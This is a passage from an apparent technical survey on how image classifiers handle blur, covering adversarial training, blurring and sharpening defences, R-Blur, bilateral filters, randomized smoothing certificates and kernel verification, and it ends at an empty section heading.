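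The training objective may explain why this happens. In natural images, broad patterns are strong and fine detail is faint. Suppose an image contains a broad pattern with a norm of 5 and a fine one with a norm of 0.05, both of which point to the right class. A perturbation with a norm of 0.1 can invert the fine pattern, so that it points to the wrong class, but can only weaken the broad one to 4.9. To keep its worst-case loss low, the network has to give the fine pattern little weight, so it loses little accuracy when blur removes that pattern.

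The same reasoning could explain why there is a best radius. A perturbation of norm 1 can reverse any pattern of norm up to 0.5, including medium-sized detail that survives mild blur, so the network learns to ignore cues it could have used. Fog and reduced contrast weaken the broad patterns the network now depends on, and accuracy on both fell even at the smallest radius in the table.

Yin and colleagues also found that the adversarial perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were mostly at higher frequencies, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were more concentrated at low ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes fine detail less useful to an attacker. Adversarial training might do less to reduce a transformer's reliance on fine detail, since much of the effect of perturbations against transformers, as mentioned earlier, already comes from low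 and middle frequencies.

A better heat map does not guarantee better accuracy on blur. Noise training changes the heat map in a similar way, yet a network that Kireev and colleagues trained only on noisy images scored 78.8% under defocus, 5 points below the ordinary network. They suggest that the noise-trained network had adapted too closely to one strength of noise. When they left half of the training images clean, accuracy rose to 86.5%. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it covers perturbations of all sizes up to the radius.

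### Why errors under noise imply nearby adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and errors on adversarially perturbed images come from the same cause. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat surface. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts the image randomly in every direction, but only its movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That movement is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If noise causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

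d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard Gaussian number falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away.

The noise has a typical norm of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Almost all of the noise is parallel to the decision boundary and has no effect. An attacker can direct the whole perturbation toward the boundary, so a classifier that withstands 99% of large random perturbations can still fail on a tiny one chosen by an attacker.

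The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested whether it held anyway. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance PGD found was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be classified as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so an estimate based on the noise error rate for one label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

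A weaker theorem applies to classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If noise around an image causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). A classifier can therefore keep errors far from noisy images only by making few errors on them. The theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean image, so it does not prove the linear formula for neural networks.

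Ford and colleagues used this link to test published defences. Several defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective also failed to improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, which is much easier to measure than the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also report accuracy on common corruptions.

### Why the argument does not carry over to blur

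The link between the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error depends on the noise being equally likely to go in every direction. A given blur kernel moves a given image in only one direction. As the radius of a defocus disk grows, the blurred versions of an image trace a curve through a 3,072-dimensional space. Motion blur also has an angle, so its versions form a surface. These curves and surfaces have no volume in that space, so the error rate on them does not determine how close the nearest error is.

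If severe defocus moves an image by 2.98 and the classifier then gets it wrong, we know only that an error lies within 2.98 of the original. If the classifier gets the blurred image right, the nearest error could still be 0.05 away in another direction, because the blur may have moved the image parallel to the decision boundary.

Conversely, a network with no errors within 0.1 of any test image can still misclassify every severely defocused one. Guaranteeing correct classification of those images would require a radius of about 3, but adversarial training at a radius of 1 already gave lower accuracy on defocused images than ordinary training did.

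The accuracy figures are consistent with this. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 83.4%, a gain more than ten times as large as the one on defocus blur. Ford and colleagues describe the relationship as more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

### Whether adversarial robustness survives on blurred images

A network that resists adversarial perturbations on sharp images may not resist them on blurred ones. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks for this kind of failure. They took images altered by the 15 common corruptions and images from four other collections, searched for an adversarial perturbation of each image, and measured robustness as the share that the network still classified correctly.

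Robustness fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with the ℓ∞ norm, 20 for those trained with the ℓ2 norm and 27 for ImageNet networks. For the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 networks, the average drop was 30 points under fog and 32 under reduced contrast, but 8 to 12 under the three kinds of noise. The overall averages are weak evidence about blur because the four blurs make up only about 13% of the score.

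Some loss of robustness under blur is unavoidable when the perturbation radius stays the same. Convolution with a blur kernel never moves two images further apart, and it usually brings them closer. Suppose two images of different classes differ only in a pattern that repeats every ten pixels, and the difference has a norm of 2. Gaussian blur with σ = 4 leaves 4% of that contrast, so the blurred images are only 0.08 apart. A perturbation with a norm of 0.5 can turn one into the other, so no classifier can be robust on both. The drop in robustness on blurred images therefore reflects both a failure to generalise and a harder task.

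For most shifts, networks' robustness on the original images predicted their robustness on the shifted images well, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variation between networks. Li and colleagues name exceptions including noise, fog and contrast, but not blur. They conclude that further gains on the original images will bring diminishing returns, because the most robust networks lost the most percentage points. However, in their main comparison, the best network kept a slightly larger share of its robustness (63%, falling from 70.7% to 44.4%) than the weakest (58%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%).

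Extending the lines to a network with perfect robustness on the original images gives an estimated ceiling for current methods. Across all the shifts combined, this ceiling was 66% and 71% for the two CIFAR-10 groups and 43% for ImageNet. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the robustness of any existing network.

Training for corruptions, however, gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods from a public ranking for corrupted images, one of them by Kireev and colleagues. The table compares these methods with PGD training on CIFAR-10. "Shifted" means the average over corruptions and other datasets, and the perturbation radius is 8/255.

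| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Robustness, original | Robustness, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Most robust network tested (much larger) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Kireev and colleagues' method, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck, first in the corruption ranking | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

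Kireev and colleagues' method also uses adversarial perturbations in training. Their small radius works well for corruptions but leaves the network defenceless against adversarial perturbations of radius 8/255. The most adversarially robust network was larger than the ResNet-18 trained for corruptions, but less accurate on shifted images. None of these methods alone provides robustness to both corruptions and adversarial perturbations.

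Combining the two approaches has not solved this yet. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains on several kinds of attack to find features that stay reliable across them. Its robustness on shifted images was 26.2%, lower than the 30.2% from plain PGD training. They suggest looking for features that stay reliable across different groups of images instead of different attacks.

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on a labelled dataset, whereas developers now often start from a large pretrained model. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* studies both adversarial perturbations and distribution shift in fine-tuned pretrained models, but its shifts are changes of background and style, not blur. It is therefore still unknown whether adversarial fine-tuning with a small radius would help a web-scale model classify blurred images. The small gains on ImageNet-100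 are a reason to expect only a modest benefit.

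## Blurring and sharpening as defences against adversarial perturbations

Blurring an image before classifying it takes little computation and may defend against adversarial perturbations. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against ordinarily trained networks lie mostly at higher frequencies, so a mild blur should remove much of them and leave the object's outline almost intact. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, reported that a small averaging filter recovered many perturbed images.

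Perturbations can also be coarse. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found that clean and perturbed images differed mainly at low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the harmful frequencies vary between datasets, which may explain why studies disagree. Blurring an image enough to remove the coarse part of a perturbation would also remove shapes that the classifier needs.

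### Attackers who know about the filter

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested an averaging filter 3 pixels wide. When the attacker did not know about the filter, blurring undid 80% of the perturbations that only narrowly fooled the network. Perturbations had to be three times as large to survive the blur. The researchers then attacked the filter and the network together, treating F′(x) = F(blur(x)) as the network to fool. On average, this attack needed perturbations no larger than those needed without the filter.

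Blurring fails as a defence because the attacker can choose a perturbation that passes through the filter. Blurring is linear, so the classifier receives blur(x + δ) = blur(x) + blur(δ). Computing the gradient through a Gaussian filter multiplies each of the gradient's frequency components by the filter's transfer function H(f), so each step of the attack favours patterns that survive blurring. The attacker has many such patterns available, because ordinary networks are sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies.

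Defences against adversarial perturbations can appear more robust than they are. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradients an attacker follows unreliable, but small changes to an image could still cause errors. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

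Two of the new techniques apply to filters. If a filter has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the image through it but computes the gradient as if the filter did nothing. This works because a filter that preserves the picture returns nearly the same image. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One defeated defence, which cleaned images before classification, fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack. Adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the version tested kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of about 8/255.

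Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a single-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, or attacks not becoming more successful as the perturbation radius grows. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although some defences with obfuscated gradients do not show them. A claim of robustness is therefore convincing only if someone has tested the defence with attacks designed to defeat it.

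### R-Blur

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that constant exposure to blurry peripheral vision helps to make human sight robust. Their method, R-Blur, imitates this by processing each image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and choose a fixation point.
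2. Make a colour copy and a greyscale copy.
3. Estimate how sharp colour vision and greyscale vision would be at each pixel, given its distance from the fixation point.
4. Blur each copy with a Gaussian whose σ at each pixel is 0.05·W·(1 − D), where W is the image width and D the estimated sharpness of vision.
5. Blend the two copies so that colour fades away from the fixation point.

Far from the fixation point, σ reaches about 11 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. During training, the fixation point is random. At test time, a second network predicts five points where a person is likely to look, and the classifier combines its outputs for all five.

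The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.008, about 2 brightness levels out of 255. VOneBlock is a fixed first stage that imitates an early visual area of the brain.

| Network | Clean | Common corruptions | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
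| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur was the most accurate on corrupted images, but adversarial training was far more accurate under attack. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points. Results on Ecoset, a collection of 565 everyday categories, followed the same pattern. The attacks were mild, yet R-Blur's accuracy on these two datasets had already fallen to 18–22% at a radius of 0.004, about one brightness level.

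Shah and Raj think that better fixation points could recover the accuracy R-Blur loses on clean images. When they tried 49 fixation points per image and counted the image as correctly classified if any of them led to the right label, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 points. This overstates the potential gain, because R-Blur gets 49 guesses and the ordinary network only one.

The evaluation of R-Blur included checks for obfuscated gradients. The random noise was fixed in advance, so the attacker did not have to guess it, and the attack ran for up to 100 steps. The attack's success rate levelled off at 50 steps and was only 0.1% lower at 25, the number used in most tests. Averaging ten gradients per step made no difference. Computing the gradient as if R-Blur did nothing made the attack weaker, which suggests that the true gradients were useful to the attacker.

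Shah and Raj did not test attacks on the choice of fixation points. They chose the points from the clean image and kept them fixed, but in use the system would choose them from the perturbed image. An attacker could then try to move the fixation points away from the object as well as change the classifier's output.

R-Blur's robustness also comes more from noise during training than from blur. When the researchers removed one component at a time, this noise mattered most, followed by the blur that varies across the image. Uniform blur with σ = 10.5 improved robustness only very slightly and lowered clean accuracy. Raising the multiplier in the blur formula above 0.01 (a maximum σ of about 2 pixels) made little difference to accuracy or robustness.

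### Sharpening before the attack

A defender who handles an image before the attacker does can change the image itself. Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider someone who intercepts photographs on their way to a website and perturbs them. Before uploading a photograph, the user's software searches for a nearly identical version x_r that is harder to attack:

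min over x_r, max over x′, of L(x′, c), with ‖x_r − x‖ ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x_r‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original, c the classifier's answer for it, x′ the attacked image, and δ and ε the largest changes allowed to the defender and the attacker. The search is slow and requires access to a trained classifier.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, replace the search with ordinary sharpening:

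x_r = x + α·(K ∗ x), clipped to the valid brightness range.

K ∗ x is the Laplacian response, which measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours, and α sets the strength of the sharpening. With the usual weights (8 in the centre and −1 around it), α = 0.25 multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes repeating every four pixels by 2.5, but that of stripes repeating every 20 pixels by only 1.07.

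Liang and Pun chose sharpening after comparing the Laplacian response with adversarial perturbations. They computed perturbations of the same image for ten networks, averaged them to find what the networks' weaknesses had in common, and measured the cosine similarity

η = (K ∗ x)·δ̄ / (‖K ∗ x‖ ‖δ̄‖),

where δ̄ is the average perturbation. The similarity was close to zero for a single network or after only a few attack steps. With ten networks and many steps, it reached about 0.2 in size, and nearly 0.3 in the fifth of the image with the strongest response.

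The sign was negative, so the shared perturbation tends to weaken the image's fine detail, much as a faint blur would. The effect is real, since two unrelated random vectors with as many values as these images would typically have a similarity of about 0.003. But it is small, because a similarity of 0.2 means that only 4% of the perturbation's squared norm lies along the Laplacian response. Liang and Pun call this a critical component of the shared weakness, which seems too strong for so small a share.

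Sharpening still made attacks less successful. In one test, the attacker used a ResNet-50 to compute perturbations of radius 16/255, aiming to make eight other networks give a particular wrong label. Sharpening reduced the average success rate from 10.7% to 4.1%. For attacks that aimed at any wrong label, it reduced the success rate by 12.7 percentage points when the attacker computed the perturbation on one network and by 14.7 points on several. It also slightly lowered the success rate against adversarially trained networks, from 12.1% to 10.3%.

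All of these attacks transfer a perturbation from networks the attacker has to a network the attacker has never seen. The experiments do not include an attacker who has access to the target network, or one who knows about the sharpening and reverses it. Reversing it should be easy, because the filter never reduces the contrast of any frequency, so dividing by its transfer function does not amplify noise as deblurring does. An attacker who knows α could recover the original photograph, apart from clipping and rounding errors, then perturb it and send it on. Moon and colleagues considered attackers who try to guess the original, and Liang and Pun's method needs the same test.

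The study also provides some of the missing evidence on over-sharpened images. Accuracy on unattacked images changed by an average of 0.2% with α = 0.10 and 1.5% with α = 0.25. Although α = 0.25 more than doubles the contrast of some fine detail, it harmed accuracy far less than moderate blur usually does. This supports the earlier expectation that ordinary sharpening is a much milder shift than defocus, at least for this one set of test photographs.

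### Why blurring and sharpening can both help

Blurring removes fine detail and sharpening amplifies it, but both can protect a classifier because they happen at different times. Blurring after the attack removes part of the perturbation along with part of the image, while sharpening before the attack strengthens the image but not the perturbation.

Suppose a photograph contains stripes that repeat every four pixels with a contrast of 10, and an attacker adds a pattern that reduces their contrast to 6. If the defender sharpens the photograph with α = 0.25 before the attack, the stripes' contrast rises to 25 and the same perturbation reduces it to 21, so they keep 84% of their contrast instead of 60%. Sharpening after the attack would raise the contrast from 6 to 15, which is 60% of 25.

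Blurring after the attack does not change this proportion either. With σ = 1, the attacked stripes fall to about 1.7 and the unattacked ones to 2.9. Blurring helps only because both sets of stripes are then faint, so the classifier's answer depends more on coarse patterns. An attacker who doesn't expect the blur may leave those patterns almost untouched, but one who expects it will attack them.

### Noise and bilateral filters

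A bilateral filter, which Burgert and colleagues used to suppress texture, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are farther away or differ more in brightness. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to each image and then apply a bilateral filter repeatedly, both in training and in use. With one of their settings, a neighbour that differs by 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 keeps 84% of its weight, while one that differs by 0.2 keeps almost none. The filter therefore averages away brightness changes as small as a typical perturbation but preserves strong edges.

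They argue that noise and filtering protect against errors in different places. A filter pulls a perturbed image back towards the original, so it fails if a thin region of errors reaches close to the original. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which will usually take it out of a thin region but not out of a thick one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. In the last column, the attacker averages gradients over random noise.

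| Preparation of images | Clean | Iterative attack | Attack that averages over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter alone gave almost no protection, which is consistent with the general objection. Combining it with noise gave more protection than the separate results would suggest, but about half of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker accounted for the noise. The 18.9% figure may still be too high, because this attack averaged only two gradients per step. On ten ImageNet classes, the combination did no better than noise alone against the ordinary iterative attack (37.9% versus 38.2%).

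Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. Their largest network scored 74.3% under a standard set of attacks, slightly above the 73.7% of the best published network in their comparison. When the attacks averaged over the noise, its score fell to 73.0%, erasing the lead. The network was still impressively efficient, as it was about half the size of the best published one and used a tenth as many artificial training images.

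Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. The method still improved robustness by at least 5.5 points at the usual radius. At larger radii its advantage was much smaller than under the other attacks, and they suspect that the filter had been obscuring the gradients. Some of the protection therefore seems real, but its size depends on the attack.

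### Whether the same methods help with blurred photographs

R-Blur is the only one of these methods with published results on both adversarial perturbations and common corruptions. It improved robustness to both. In the same tests, adversarial training withstood attacks more than twice as well as R-Blur, but on corrupted images it did worse than R-Blur and barely beat the ordinary network.

R-Blur's corruption score is also weak evidence of how it handles unseen blur. Shah and Raj left Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise out of the test because R-Blur uses both, but they kept defocus blur, which affects a classifier in nearly the same way as Gaussian blur. The score also averages 17 corruptions, and R-Blur's advantage was especially large on noise. Training on a mix of sharp and blurred images could improve accuracy on blurred photographs more simply, without R-Blur's 10-point loss on clean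 ones.

The other two methods have even less to do with blurred photographs. Stalder and colleagues tested random noise but not blur, and a bilateral filter preserves the crisp edges that defocus softens, so training with it does little to prepare a network for soft edges. Sharpening could restore some of the contrast that a mild blur removes, but Liang and Pun tested it only as protection against attacks. Their finding that shared perturbations weaken fine detail hints that vulnerability to attacks and to blur has a common cause, since a network that depended less on such detail should be harder to fool in this way and cope better with blur. But this weakening explains only 4% of the perturbation, so most of the vulnerability to attacks must come from something else.

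## Blur chosen by an adversary, and guarantees against it

Blur becomes a question of adversarial robustness when an adversary chooses it. Even without a real adversary, accuracy under the worst blur matters wherever a rare mistake would be serious, because an app that receives millions of photographs will sooner or later get the kind of blur its classifier handles worst.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

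Let c(x, k) be 1 if a classifier labels image x correctly after blurring with kernel k, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can summarise these results in three ways:

- Average-case accuracy is the average of c(x, k) over the test images and over kernels drawn at random. ImageNet-C gives this kind of score for motion blur, because its code picks the angle of each streak at random.
- Worst-of-a-set accuracy counts an image as correct only if c(x, k) = 1 for every kernel on a finite list.
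- Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if c(x, k) = 1 for every kernel in a whole family, such as streaks of a given length at any angle.

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 100 photographs, each blurred in turn with streaks at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each angle causes errors on ten photographs, with no overlap between angles, so the average-case accuracy is 90%. An adversary who picks one of the four angles for each photograph can cause 40 errors, so the worst-of-a-set accuracy is 60%. If another 15 photographs fail only at angles in between, such as 20°, the worst-case accuracy is 45%. If all the errors fell on the same ten photographs, all three scores would be 90%, so the average alone cannot show how much an adversary could gain.

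Trying more kernels can lower the worst-of-a-set score but never raise it, so that score is never below the worst-case score. The two are equal if the set includes every possible kernel. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, use this fact for square averaging filters. The side of such a filter is a whole number of pixels and cannot exceed the shorter side of the image. An image whose shorter side is 224 pixels therefore has only 223 blurred versions, from 2 × 2 to 224 × 224, and checking them all gives an exact guarantee. Angles, Gaussian widths and the paths of a shaking hand vary continuously, so no finite list can include every value.

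Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, studied motion blur chosen to mislead a network. Their attack had a high success rate, and they also tried to make the blurred images look natural. They conclude that such blur might occur in the real world. A high success rate shows that worst-case accuracy is low, but, as with the defences in the previous section, a failed attack would not show that it is high, because only a proof can rule out a better attack.

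### Voting over random extra blur

Proofs about small adversarial perturbations help little with blur, because blur changes an image by much more than they cover. In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) instead prove guarantees about the blur itself. Their method for Gaussian blur relies on the fact that the variances (σ²) of successive Gaussian blurs add up.

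The method blurs each image many times, with a random extra variance β each time, and lets the classifier vote on the label. It draws β from an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average extra variance is 1/λ and the probability that β exceeds t is e^(−λt). Let pA be the share of votes for the winning class A, and pB the share for the runner-up B. If an adversary has already blurred the image with variance α, the votes change as follows:

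1. The total variance is now α + β, so the classifier never votes on a version with a total variance below α.
2. On the original image, versions below α supplied a share 1 − e^(−λα) of the votes. These votes disappear.
3. The remaining votes keep their relative weights, because an exponential distribution has the same shape beyond any starting point. Each now counts e^(λα) times as much, so that the shares again sum to one.
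4. In the worst case, all the votes that disappeared were for A. The new share for A is then e^(λα)(pA − 1 + e^(−λα)), and the new share for B is e^(λα)pB.

Class A still wins if pA − 1 + e^(−λα) > pB. Solving for α gives

α < (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − pA + pB)).

Li and colleagues derive the same bound from a more general theorem, which relies on a standard result about how well a statistical test can distinguish two distributions.

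With vote shares of pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the bound is ln(50)/λ, or about 3.9/λ. For ImageNet, the researchers set λ to 1/10, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change for any added variance below 39, which is a σ of about 6.3 pixels. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the bound falls to 1.6/λ, or a σ of about 4 pixels with the same λ.

The exponential distribution suits blur because an adversary can add variance but not remove it. If the random variances have the same spread and the votes are again 0.99 and 0.01, the formulas in the TSS paper give a bound of 3.9 for an exponential distribution, 3.2 for half of a bell curve and 1.7 for a uniform distribution. The exponential distribution also did best on average in experiments by Li and colleagues comparing the three.

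### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the vote gives the right label and the bound covers all the blur the adversary may add. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images from each of three datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. They estimated the vote shares from 100,000 random blurs per image, with a margin that keeps the risk of a false certificate at 0.1%. The underlying networks had been trained on images blurred in the same random way.

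| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest σ allowed to the adversary | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary network, clean images | 98.6% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network, worst of 100 random blurs | 12.2% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Voting, clean images | 96.8% | 76.2% | 59.2% |
| Voting, strongest attack tried | 91.2% | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Voting, certified | 90.6% | 63.6% | 51.6% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the values in the last two rows. On ImageNet, it is between 51.6% and 52.6%, a difference of five images. A measured score alone gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

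Much of the improvement over the ordinary network probably comes from training on blur, which the ordinary network had never done. A network trained on the same blurs might do about as well without voting, but nobody could prove it in this way. In the terms used earlier, the Gaussian blur is known blur for the voting networks.

Voting also lowered clean accuracy by 15 points on ImageNet and 12 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues write that they saw no apparent loss for the group of transformations that includes blur, but their figures for blur contradict this. Their ImageNet results show that the size of the loss depends on λ. The second column below follows from the bound if the runner-up gets all the votes that A does not.

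| Average extra variance (1/λ) | Votes needed to certify σ = 6 | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

The vote has to be almost unanimous when little extra blur is added. A smaller majority is enough when a lot is added, but the classifier then works from blurrier images and gets more of them wrong.

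### What the Gaussian guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only Gaussian kernels. A disk or streak blur followed by a Gaussian blur is not equivalent to a wider Gaussian blur, so the guarantee does not cover even slight defocus from a real lens. Accuracy may still transfer, since measurements show that networks respond similarly to disks and Gaussians of equal spread, but this has not been proven. Transfer to other corruptions was limited. A TSS network trained on blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together scored 21.9% on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix.

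The proof also assumes exact convolution. A camera or a program rounds the blurred image to 256 levels before the classifier blurs it again, so the result differs slightly from a single blur. Resampling causes a similar mismatch in rotation, and Li and colleagues include an upper limit on that error in their guarantee, but they treat Gaussian blur as exact. In some of their tests on rotated images, they also allow for an arbitrary extra change with a norm of up to 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Rounding a colour image 224 pixels square typically changes it by about 0.44, so this allowance would not cover it. Rounding errors this faint will seldom change a vote, but the proof does not rule it out.

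Image borders cause a further mismatch. A real lens spreads light into the frame from objects just outside it. Software doesn't have that light and must fill in the surroundings, for example with black or with a mirror image of the picture. The two blurs therefore do not combine near the edges as the formula requires.

Finally, the bound is computed from the sharp image, but someone using the classifier often has only the blurred one. The same reasoning works in reverse but gives a much smaller bound. If the votes on the blurred image are pA and pB, the sharp original is certain to get the same label only if the blur's variance was below (1/λ) ln(1 + pA − pB). With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this limit is 0.68/λ instead of 3.9/λ.

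### Bounds for a whole shifted distribution

A TSS certificate applies to one image at a time. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound the average accuracy over all the images a classifier might receive. They measure the size of a shift by its Wasserstein distance ε, which here is the average amount of alteration needed to turn the original distribution into the shifted one. The method alters each image at random once before classifying it, and the guarantee is

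accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε).

The function ψ describes how quickly the random versions of two images stop overlapping as the distance between the images grows. If an altered copy of an image is at distance d from the original, the classifier's chances of being right on the two differ by at most ψ(d). Because ψ flattens as d grows, the average of ψ(d) over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance.

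Kumar and colleagues applied this to changes in colour, hue, and brightness and saturation on CIFAR-10, but not to blur. Their theorem requires alterations that add up, so it should extend to Gaussian blur, with distance measured in added variance. With exponential draws, ψ(ε) = 1 − e^(−λε), the share of votes lost in the derivation above. If λ is 1/10 and the average added variance is 1, accuracy can fall by at most 9.5 points, for example from 80% to 70.5%. This bound holds whether every photograph gains a variance of 1 or one in ten gains a variance of 10, even if an adversary concentrates the blur on the most vulnerable images.

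This bound covers every mix of blurs with the same average, including mixes that nobody has collected, whereas a score measured on a blurred test set applies only to the mix in that set. The bound requires that the average is known and that the images differ only in blur. If the subjects or the lighting also change, no amount of blur turns one distribution into the other, so the distance is infinite and the bound is useless. A bound on average accuracy also doesn't guarantee accuracy for any particular image or class, since all the lost accuracy could fall on a single class.

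### Verification over families of kernels

Formal verification analyses the network itself rather than a sample of its votes. A verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in a given set. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the verifier has proved that the network classifies the whole set correctly. Otherwise, it may find a misclassified input or fail to decide.

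Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, apply this to box blur (plain averaging over a square), motion blur at four angles, and sharpening. They mix the chosen kernel P with the identity kernel I, which leaves an image unchanged:

K(z) = (1 − z)·I + z·P, with z between 0 and a chosen maximum strength.

For a diagonal streak three pixels long, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the weights at the two ends are z/3, so every pixel of the blurred image changes linearly with z. For example, the same weights applied along a row turn 0, 9, 0 into 3z, 9 − 6z, 3z. The researchers add this calculation to the front of the network as an extra layer, so the combined network's only input is z. If the limits on its outputs are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the range of z and checks each part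 separately.

An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, covers every kernel of a given size whose weights lie between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. In the same row, all three pixels could then be anything from 0 to 9, so the set includes many images that no blur could produce. Brückner and Lomuscio tried this method on all their networks, and it verified no images, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

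Their own method worked on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images they proved would keep their label at every strength up to z = 1.

| Kernel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 7 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |

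The verifier found a counterexample for each of the remaining images, so apart from rounding, these counts are exact worst-case results for the 50 images. Testing only a few values of z would give just an upper limit.

The sharpening results add to the limited evidence on over-sharpened images. The 3-pixel version is the usual sharpening formula from the start of the report with a = 1, and the network was robust to it at every strength on 46 of 50 images. Direction mattered more on MNIST. With 9-pixel motion blur at full strength, the network was robust in 36 of 45 test cases at 90° but only 13 at 135°. A score averaged over random angles would hide the weakness at 135°.

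The families cover only some of the blurs they are named after. Real defocus at half strength has a smaller disk, whereas K(0.5) averages the sharp image and the fully blurred one. Proving a label safe for a 9-pixel kernel therefore doesn't prove it safe for a 7-pixel one. In the 135° row, at least two images passed with 9 pixels and failed with 7. The proofs also don't cover angles between the four tested.

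### Closer to real cameras

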